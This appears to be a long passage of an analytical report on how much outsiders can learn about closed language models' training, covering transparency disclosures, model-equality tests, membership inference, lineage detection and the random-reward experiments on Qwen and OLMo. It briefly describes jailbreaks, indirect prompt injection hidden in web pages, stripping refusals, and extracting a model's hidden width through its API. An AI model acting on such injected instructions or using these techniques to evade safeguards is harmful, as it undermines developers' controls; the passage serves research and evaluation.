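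### Pretraining data

The summary for Astra is the fullest public account of the model's data. OpenAI chose the highest available band for each medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These bands have no upper limit, so 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion would be reported in the same band.

OpenAI names one public text dataset, Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), and one crawler of its own, GPTBot. It describes the crawled websites by type, such as research repositories, government resources and community sites, without naming any. The company also used material from partners and, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, users' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Professionals created some of the data, as examples of office and other knowledge work.

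The summary lists web pages and source code among the text OpenAI used but gives no proportions, so an outsider can't tell whether code made up 5 per cent of the text or 50. OpenAI reports filtering web text for quality, which gives a little support to the view that large developers choose their material carefully. But the summary includes no filtering rule and no figure for social media posts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the short, popular text that might harm ChatGPT remained.

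Anthropic is no more specific. It describes the data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The company removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the text. In its review *Claude Opus 5*, AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Ireland, concluded that Anthropic's training-data summaries on the whole describe the data only at a high level.

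Google released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi summarises its 14-page model card as reporting "the usual variety of data sources" and typical training methods. Google also published a 217-page safety report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Its contents list places model training under safety mitigations and gives it about a page.

General descriptions like these earn few points in the Index. Wan and colleagues asked each company for its five largest sources of data from users of its own products. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google's entry for this indicator opens with a general description of the pretraining dataset and received a score of zero. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for data properties.

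Dates are an exception, because even a single date can be useful. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of data collection for Astra. If researchers write new test questions after that date, and do not adapt them from old ones, they can be fairly sure that the questions were not in the training data. The date is much less help with an established test, whose questions may have been on the web for years.

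OpenAI also separates seen from unseen material in one of its own safety tests. It measured how well Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. Other AI models wrote the prompts, and OpenAI reports that half the prompts in each test came from an attacker model it had not used to generate training data. This shows that a developer can describe how a test relates to the training data without publishing the data. It doesn't measure how much the two overlap, though, because a new attacker may still write prompts much like the old ones.

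### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train new models on text generated by older ones. The older model is often called a teacher, and the new model can pick up its style and habits as well as its answers. Two models that learned from the same teacher may share a mechanism that researchers would not expect from their separate architectures and web data.

Outsiders know more than they did in 2025 about which models are used to make new ones. OpenAI earned no points for o3 in the model information category, which includes the models from which a new one derives. For Astra, OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. It says unnamed specialised internal models and third-party models also produced data, for purposes that may include instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. Anthropic refers only to "other models".

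OpenAI does not publish how much of this text it used. Text from GPT-5.6 could make up a tiny or a large part of Astra's training, and the consequences for transport depend on which. An outsider who knows the teachers' names would also need to know how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6.

### Training after pretraining

The system card's paragraph on reinforcement learning describes OpenAI's reasoning models in general. They learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, to try different strategies and to recognise mistakes. The paragraph confirms that Astra went through a stage of training that many downloadable models lack or have in a different form, but omits the problems OpenAI used, how it scored the answers and how long the stage lasted.

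Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. An outsider comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore knows of at least two mechanisms that differ. The outsider can draw a selection node for each, but cannot calculate the effect of either change.

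The safety sections are more specific. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for ways to make a model misbehave. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks in OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23 per cent. OpenAI also included rules for users under 18 in the later training and taught the model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as a possible risk.

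Suppose a researcher finds a wording that gets past an open-weight model's refusals. The card gives them good reason to doubt that the finding applies to Astra, because the open-weight model has probably not had the same adversarial training. Such disclosures mostly reveal differences between models. They can stop an outsider from wrongly applying a finding from one model to another, but don't provide the information about similarities needed to infer that a finding does carry over.

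About half of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed the stages of training and the objective of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Seven listed the capabilities they had specifically trained for after pretraining. Only IBM released code that others could use to train its model.

### Compute and surrounding software

The amount of computing power used to train a model would give outsiders a rough idea of its scale. OpenAI and Anthropic earned none of the nine points for compute, and Google and xAI earned one each. Wan and colleagues note that companies are most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most compute to train. Nine of the 13 companies named their compute supplier, a detail that Wan and colleagues consider especially easy to disclose.

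Google also discloses that it trained Gemini 4 Argon on its own chips, called TPUs, using the software JAX and ML Pathways. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists the same software for the earlier model. These details help little with transport, since the same chips and software can train very different models.

Companies disclose more about the software that surrounds a model. Anthropic earned all four points for its policy on model behaviour, which means it publishes the system prompt for at least one product and lets users see text the model generates before its final answer. OpenAI, Google and xAI each earned three. Every company in the Index publishes a change log, but six, including Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, do not explain how they number and retire versions.

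This software can make a developer's results hard to compare with an outsider's. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on Astra without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, such as classifiers that detect dangerous requests. An outsider who repeats the tests through ChatGPT would test the model and safeguards together.

### Open weights without an open recipe

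The source model is often poorly documented too. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all let people download the models that the Index covers. They earned 75 per cent of the points for model information but 20 per cent for data properties, where their one point out of five was for the size of the training data. None of them sufficiently disclosed which languages or subjects the data covered, or described the data well enough for anyone to recreate it.

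Meta and Alibaba also made the four models used in the junk-text experiment. The researchers knew exactly which tweets they had added, but the Index scores for later models from the same companies suggest that they could find out much less about the models' earlier training data. If Llama's original data already contained many similar posts, adding more might affect it differently from a model trained on few.

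Google released Gemma 4, an open-weight model, in 2026. NVIDIA's page for the 31-billion-parameter version describes the training data as web documents, code, images and audio in more than 140 languages, with a cutoff date of January 2025. The page lists the labelling method for the training data as "Undisclosed", along with all three entries on the test data.

IBM scored 95 overall for Granite 3.3, the highest score in the Index's three editions, and earned all 34 upstream points. It is the only one of the 13 companies to describe its data in enough detail for others to replicate it and to give outside parties, such as auditors, access to it. IBM also publishes its estimate that Granite 3 8B cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run.

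A researcher could know the source model's recipe by experimenting on a model like Granite, or on a fully open model from a university or non-profit, which the Index does not cover. But an 8-billion-parameter model that cost $10 million is probably far smaller than Astra or Argon, and an effect of training may change with scale, so a better-documented source can resemble the target less. The target's recipe would also still be unknown, and IBM has not published its train-test overlap either.

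### Why companies keep the recipe private

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was withholding the model's size and architecture, its hardware and training compute, the construction of its dataset and its training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The company had been more open in 2020, when it published the number of parameters and the data mixture for GPT-3.

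Competition is the simplest explanation for secrecy about methods and compute, since a rival could copy a successful method. Wan and colleagues think companies have invested so much in computing infrastructure that they now see it as an advantage worth protecting. To explain secrecy about data, they point to copyright lawsuits. Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and a company that lists its sources is easier to sue. They suggest that fear of liability also makes companies report less about risks than about capabilities, which help sell the product.

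Security is a more plausible reason for withholding some details than others. Publishing exactly how a filter detects requests for help with a weapon could make the filter easier to evade, but a breakdown of the training data by language would hardly help an attacker. Anthropic and Google both earned the Index's point for describing how they protect their weights from theft, one of the more sensitive subjects it covers, yet both have cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information.

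Wan and colleagues argue that industry-wide pressures can't explain why companies differ so much, and conclude that transparency is largely a matter of choice. IBM earned every upstream point, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Even without these three, they write, every large upstream category has one company at zero and another at 90 per cent. Their scores support this claim for data acquisition, where AI21 Labs earned 92 per cent and xAI nothing, and for compute, where Writer, an American company that sells to businesses, earned 100 per cent. They do not support it for data properties, where the highest score without IBM is Writer's 40 per cent.

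The most open companies may also have less to lose by publishing training details. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, all focus on business customers, who may value documentation more than the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the most capable model, and all three scored zero on data properties. IBM's example shows that a company can publish a full training recipe and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence of how doing the same would affect OpenAI.

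None of these motives fully explains why companies do not publish train-test overlap. The figure doesn't identify any copyrighted source and wouldn't help a rival or an attacker much. But a high overlap would make a company's test scores less impressive, and companies use those scores in their marketing. Some companies may never have measured it. A developer earns the point on the Index only if it both measures the overlap and discloses it, so a zero could mean either that a company is hiding the number or that it doesn't know it.

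## What outsiders can work out from a closed model's behaviour

Anyone with an account can send a closed model thousands of prompts and study its answers. Researchers have tried to use such answers to recover facts that developers withhold, including whether two services run the same model, how wide a model's layers are, which texts it trained on and which older models it derives from. Their clearest successes have come on models whose weights or training data are public, so the testers already knew a good deal about them.

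### What stands between the researcher and the model

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems with drawing scientific conclusions from a closed model. The first, which they call the versioning problem, is that a company may change the model without announcing it. OpenAI has offered three dated versions of GPT-4o, for example, and the default could move from one to another with each release. The second is that some products adapt to a customer's past conversations. The third is that nobody can repeat experiments on a model once the company retires it, and both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number comparison have already been retired. Developers could guarantee that researchers can choose an exact version and that old versions will stay available for a reasonable time, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does.

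An observer sees only what the whole system does, so hidden prompts, filters and tools make it hard to tell which part is responsible for a behaviour. This is the credit assignment problem. A system with a calculator, for example, does arithmetic better than the language model inside it. Even without tools, the text depends on the decoding strategy, the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities. A system that always picks the most likely token writes differently from one that draws at random, and companies generally do not state which rule they use. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for an outsider to solve the credit assignment problem.

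A closed model returns text and little else, but many tests need the probability the model assigns to words the researcher chooses. For example, a researcher might test whether a model's text fits the physical world with a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something instead. The researcher would compare the probability of "leaves", which is unusual but would work, with that of "water", which would not. Without these probabilities, the researcher can ask the model to choose between the two words, but that is a different task, and it favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. A closed model could therefore seem to understand more than an open-weight one because of the test's format.

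Michaelov and colleagues use these problems to judge which kinds of research each type of model can support:

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
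| Compare models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model through its outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain a model through its internal workings | No | Sometimes |

The "sometimes" in the last row covers questions about where a mechanism came from. A researcher who has the weights can find the part of a network that adds numbers and alter it to confirm what it does. They may also need the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to learn which texts produced that part. Several training runs with different random starts would strengthen the conclusion. A few fully open model families, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with both data and checkpoints.

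Outsiders can show that a closed model is capable of something from a single instance, as long as the claim concerns only what the system did. If a chatbot has given one user dangerous medical advice, it can give such advice, however it was trained. Many existence claims also depend on facts beyond the observed behaviour. For example, "The system can solve mathematical problems it has never seen" implies that the problems were not in the training data, and outsiders cannot establish that from a correct answer.

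Michaelov and colleagues also accept that if the versioning problem were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete commercial products, though they wouldn't learn why one does better. Such a comparison is enough for a hospital choosing between two products, because it will use the product with its filters and hidden prompts and doesn't need to know which component makes it better. The hospital does need the results to hold next month, so it can repeat the evaluation or check whether the product has changed.

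### Testing whether two services run the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two APIs (interfaces through which software can use a model) serve the same model with the same settings. The tester sends both APIs the same prompts and collects several answers to each. If the model and settings are the same, answers from different APIs should resemble each other as much as answers from a single API do. The version that worked best measures resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token.

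In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text and sampled an average of ten continuations per snippet. With the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting that someone had watermarked a model's output or quantised the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save money. It was much less likely to detect a change only from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected light fine-tuning (one pass through 1,000 examples) more than half of the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. When the second API served a different model altogether, the test detected every swap except for about a quarter of those between some members of the Llama family.

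The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven produced answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Passing the test does not prove that two models are the same. Suppose one model answers a prompt with AA or BB, each half of the time, and another answers with AB or BA, also each half of the time. The two models never give the same answer, but two answers match in one position on average whether they come from the same model or different ones, so the measured distance is zero. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of OpenAI's models, adds that a pass covers only the prompts tested. One reseller failed for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 because its answers to mathematics and science questions were statistically distinguishable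 from those of the official models.

A dishonest reseller might also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) treats as a central difficulty. Newer tests handle this better. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 substitutions it tried across 16 commercial services, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that a few hundred requests are enough to detect a substitute that produces a tenth of the answers. Its test also allows for the many legitimate ways of serving one model, and it stayed within its permitted false-alarm rate on all 26 honest services tested.

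The tester can compare a service running Llama with the published weights, but can compare a closed model only with the developer's own service or with answers saved earlier. The test can therefore show that a reseller's GPT-5 differs from OpenAI's, or that the model's answers have changed over time. Researchers who save the model's answers in March can find out in June whether their results may be out of date. This partly solves the versioning problem without the company's help, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained either version.

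### The width of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) inferred the hidden dimension of several closed OpenAI models from the output probabilities that the company's API then revealed. The hidden dimension, or width, is the number of values a model uses to represent each token between its layers. Two older models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and a later version of babbage had 1,536. OpenAI had permitted the research and confirmed these figures. The team also worked out the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

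OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the method or make it more expensive. Some of the features involved also have ordinary scientific uses, so such defences can make the information restriction problem worse. Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives the probability of a token chosen by the user.

Width is only a rough guide to size. In Meta's first LLaMA family, the model with 65 billion parameters is only twice as wide as the one with 7 billion. The measured width can also mislead. When Carlini and colleagues tried their method on GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768, they got 757, because the model in effect uses only that many dimensions. They also showed that a provider could make the same model look 1,024 wide. Their method recovers a single layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend it to the others. An outsider who knew GPT-3.5 Turbo's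 exact width would still need selection nodes for its data and every stage of its training.

### Whether a text was in the training data

Train-test overlap would be more useful to recover. Membership inference tests are meant to determine whether a model trained on a particular text. Most start from the probability the model assigns to the text, which tends to be higher if the model trained on it. Researchers often measure a test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

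Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data are public. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. One reason is that a language model is usually trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, so the text leaves little trace. Scores were higher for models trained on the same data repeatedly.

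Another reason is that seen and unseen text are not sharply separated. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also occurred somewhere in that data. For GitHub code the figure was 76.9 per cent. Conversely, when Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a training text, the tests confidently classified it as unseen. This is a problem for measuring train-test overlap, because a model may well benefit from having seen a test question in slightly different words.

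Earlier studies had reported much better results, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the choice of unseen texts. These were newer than the training data, so a test can tell them apart by their dates and topics without detecting whether a text was in the training data.

Those tests may have been too weak, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one that takes far more computation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. The team trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters. With 128 reference models for each target and one pass through a typical amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Ten passes raised it to 0.797 for one of the smaller models. Many verdicts on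 individual texts could flip when only the random order of the training data changed.

The tester needs to know the target's architecture and training setup to build the reference models, so an outsider would already have to know much about how the target was made to learn another detail this way.

The transport formula needs only the proportion of test questions the model has seen, so a test that is often wrong about single questions might still be useful. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership tests do work on language models when they combine evidence from many documents. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of seen questions and 40 per cent of unseen ones, and flags 48 per cent of the questions in a benchmark. The overlap is then

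(0.48 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40

If the test flags 45 per cent of unseen questions, the overlap is 20 per cent, and if it flags 35 per cent, the overlap is 52 per cent. In the earlier invented example, an outsider with no data on the target predicted a score between 0.5 and 0.9 after training method X. Knowing that the overlap was between 20 and 52 per cent would narrow that range to between 0.58 and 0.71. So even a poor test would help an outsider who could put limits on its false-alarm rate.

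Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that outsiders cannot prove a commercial model was trained on a particular text, because they cannot measure how often their test gives false alarms. They would have to train the same model without the text and see how often the test still flags it. Outsiders do not know the rest of the data or the training method, and could not afford the training anyway. Comparing the text with newer ones is a poor substitute because, as Duan and colleagues pointed out, the test may be detecting the texts' age instead of whether the model was trained on them. Comparing it with unpublished drafts of the same text fails too, because publishing a text can change other pages in the training data, for instance by leading people to quote it.

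One recommended test is for a publisher to add a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it. A model that wasn't trained on the article would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that number among the 1,000 likeliest of the billion possible ones. But the publisher has to add the number before the developer collects the data, and ranking the numbers requires probabilities that closed models seldom provide. Reproducing a long passage word for word can also show that a model was trained on it, but failing to reproduce one is little evidence that it wasn't. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, yet they could not get the model to reproduce any of them with a meaningful probability.

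### Parents and teachers

If outsiders could show that a target model began as a copy of the source, they could omit the selection nodes for pretraining. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to make a pretrained model misbehave work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed on unrelated models do. Inheritance runs only from parent to child, so a weakness that first appears in a fine-tuned model is no reason to expect it in the original.

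The most direct evidence of a model's ancestry is in its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a score that separates a model's fine-tuned or compressed descendants from models with an independent origin. The score also separates descendants from distilled models, which learned from another model's answers and may behave like it without inheriting its weights. Computing the score requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

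Other methods need only a model's answers. *Stemma* (2026) compares decision regions, the groups of inputs that a model treats alike. A derived model often keeps the fine detail of its parent's regions, while an independent model is less likely to have it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on texts from late in training leaving a stronger trace than earlier ones. If a product's behaviour correlates with the order in which a known model was trained on its texts, the product probably derives from that model. The tester needs a record of that order. The known model's maker has one, but an outsider usually does not unless the model is fully open.

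These methods could reveal that a company had built a closed product on an open-weight model. They are less useful for a flagship model like GPT-6 Astra, which, if OpenAI's account is right, was not built on another model.

Astra does have teachers, and detecting these from outside is harder. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that a teacher can't be reliably identified by how similar its answers are to the student's, or by how predictable one model's text is to the other. Recurring sequences of parts of speech identified the teacher more often than chance, which was one time in five, but left considerable room for improvement. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also uses grammatical patterns. It tests models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that other groups had since trained further, and its method can leave the teacher unidentified when the evidence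 is too weak.

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes detection from the finished model alone as "quite difficult". Detection is easier when the tester also has an earlier version of the student and can measure how far the student's preferences have moved towards each candidate teacher. The study covered students that each had one teacher and learned from its answers in the last stage of training. Astra had several teachers, some of them internal models that outsiders cannot query.

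### Why behaviour does not reveal the recipe

Better tests would ease some of these difficulties, but different training recipes can also produce the same behaviour. Two models might both refuse to explain how to make a certain poison. One learned the chemistry during pretraining and was later trained to refuse. The other's developer removed the chemistry from the training data and trained the model to give the same refusal. Their answers may be identical on every prompt anyone tries. If researchers then removed the refusals from both models, only the first could explain how to make the poison.

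These models agree on everything observed but differ under an intervention, like the two candidates in Bareinboim and Pearl's proof, so matching outputs don't justify removing a selection node. Two models with identical weights would respond identically to any later change in the weights, but outputs cannot prove that the weights are identical. The checks in *Training Leaves Traces* include alterations that change a model's weights without changing its function.

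Similar behaviour is still some evidence of similar training. When Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models, those from one family mostly lay close together, even when they differed greatly in size. They took this as a sign that training data matter more than scale. An outsider could reasonably use such distances in a sensitivity analysis, assuming smaller differences in mechanism between models that behave alike. The evidence is weak, though, because distillation can also make models behave alike, and models from the same developer may behave differently. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were far apart, which Gao and colleagues thought might reflect different training data or procedures.

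A detected difference is just as hard to interpret. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so an outsider who saw only the distance could not tell an altered Llama from another company's model. Quantisation, a watermark, fine-tuning and a changed decoding rule can all increase the distance. With open weights, a researcher can reproduce these possible causes one at a time. In a coding test, a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B produced nonsense where Perplexity's version produced plausible but incorrect code, which is evidence against that kind of quantisation as the explanation. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot run the same comparison on GPT-6 Astra because they do not have its weights.

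## Findings tested on several models: which held and which did not

Researchers who cannot run an experiment on a closed model can still run it on several open-weight models and compare the results. If the results disagree, at least one mechanism differs between the models, and a diagram with no selection node at that mechanism would have been wrong. The most closely studied disagreement of this kind concerns a training method that seems like it should not work on any model.

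### Random rewards in ten models

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, usually to mathematics problems, and gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, then repeated the training with four rewards that were less informative or plainly wrong. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. After 300 steps, they measured accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems.

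| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model had favoured | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had an even chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, produced almost three quarters of the gain from training with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues inferred that the training had brought out something the model learned in pretraining.

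Shao and colleagues then tried the same rewards on nine more models: a smaller Qwen2.5-Math, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four of Meta's Llama 3 models and two from the fully open OLMo 2 family. Rewarding wrong answers helped the Qwen models too. In the Llama and OLMo models, rewarding wrong answers or giving rewards at random nearly always left the score flat or lowered it. Models from the same family mostly behaved alike, which the researchers thought might reflect similar pretraining data.

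Tests also covered two published methods that need few or no correct answers. One rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains it on a single solved example. Both worked well on Qwen but, with few exceptions, did nothing for the other families. Many papers on reinforcement learning had based their conclusions mainly or entirely on Qwen, a popular choice because its weights are public and it does well at mathematics.

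Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers, although it could not run the code. It wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers and got 60.9 per cent of those right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. After training with wrong or random rewards, it wrote code in about 90 per cent or more of its answers. Prompting the model to write code also raised its score.

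Writing code more often cannot explain the whole gain of 21.4 points. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65 to 90 per cent would have lifted the overall score from 49.4 to 57.6 per cent. Even a model that always wrote code would have reached only 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points. The model must also have become more accurate when it wrote code, when it didn't, or both.

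The February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper attributes the bias towards code under random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far the algorithm can shift a token's probability, in this case by 20 per cent either way. Without this rule, the changes should cancel out, because a random reward is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, and its lower limit is 0.68, so clipping restricts a large fall but never a rise. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects roughly balance. Over many updates, whatever the model was already very likely to produce becomes more likely. On this account, random rewards help Qwen because the behaviour it was already likely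 to produce also works better.

### Test questions in Qwen's training data

Wu and colleagues suspected that the answers Qwen strongly preferred were often memorised. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete questions. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer test, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, Qwen completed none of the questions.

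The two models seem to differ greatly in train-test overlap. Qwen's overlap is probably higher than 54.6 per cent, because a model cannot reproduce everything it was trained on.

To remove the overlap, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which Qwen cannot have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on another 300. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Training with random rewards was unstable and produced no reliable gain, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards. They concluded that leaked test questions were the main reason random rewards had seemed to work. They argued that if Qwen's general strength in mathematics had been the cause, random rewards should also have worked on the new problems.

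Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data, every reward other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete a fifth of the 2024 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, but none of the 2025 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, however, so a gain of ten points amounts to about three more correct answers.

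The experiment with generated problems is less decisive than Wu and colleagues suggest, since it changed more than the overlap. The generated problems were long sums with decimal answers, unlike the problems in MATH-500, and habits that help with one kind may not help with the other. The correct reward also differed, giving partial credit for close answers because an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive.

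Part of the original gain may also come from how the researchers measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the question was formatted with the official chat template. Training with rewards largely brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reported discrepancies between the starting scores in several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results for the same models. A model that starts with an artificially low score can gain many points just by adapting to the format.

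*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation with an analysis of Qwen's layers. It argues that random and wrong rewards activate shortcuts to stored answers, which override the model's general reasoning.

### Gains in other models

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. Accuracy often rose when they switched clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. The two teams disagree about what causes the effect in the model where Shao and colleagues first reported it, even though anyone can download that model and repeat the training.

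Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. Random rewards without clipping raised the MATH-500 score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, though training broke down about 50 steps later. The model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and weaker model, did not improve as much.

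Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. If n of the G sampled answers to a question are correct, the correct answers lose on average n(G − n)/G units of the credit they should have received. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the formula can't by itself explain why strong models benefit more than weak ones. To explain that, they rely on a second result, that when most answers are correct, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers and more from failing to reward right ones.

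The distilled Llama does not clearly refute the memory explanation, because Chen and colleagues report that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. QwQ-32B, their other success, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. To rule out memorised questions, researchers needed problems that did not come from an existing test and a model with public training data.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to compare the same architecture at different points in its training, testing it on synthetic arithmetic word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct and random rewards each raised accuracy by an average of only about half a point. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. OLMo's developers then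 began mid-training, which used a smaller mixture of high-quality and task-focused data. After 5 billion tokens of this mixture, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

The gain in the last result came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Shao and colleagues found no benefit in the finished OLMo 2 7B on MATH-500, which is compatible with these figures. A researcher who tested one checkpoint with a few runs could have reported either that random rewards work on OLMo or that they don't.

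Mao and colleagues also tested the explanation based on how often a model is right. They had two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, each generate a set of answers with random rewards attached. They trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

| Source of the answers | Gain of the pretraining checkpoint | Gain of the mid-training checkpoint |
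|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Within each row, the two checkpoints were trained on the same answers with the same rewards, so the same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance. The later checkpoint still gained more, so the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. Something the model acquired between the two checkpoints changed how it responded to training.

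Two other OLMo checkpoints each answered 3.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems correctly. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. A closed model's score before such training is therefore not enough for an outsider to predict its score afterwards, even if they find a source model with exactly the same starting score.

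### Where the missing node belongs

Anyone who knows that Alibaba, Meta and the makers of OLMo each assembled their own training data would draw a selection node at the pretraining data. Researchers who tested a method only on Qwen and recommended it for language models in general in effect left this node out. It is harder to decide which variables to measure to block the paths from that node to the test score. The studies of random rewards suggest several such variables.

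| Possible reason why random rewards help | What an analyst has to know about the target | Whether an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| It has memorised test questions | Train-test overlap | Partly, from its ability to complete the questions |
| It tends to write code, and does better when it does | How often it writes code, and its accuracy with and without | Yes, if the product shows the reasoning |
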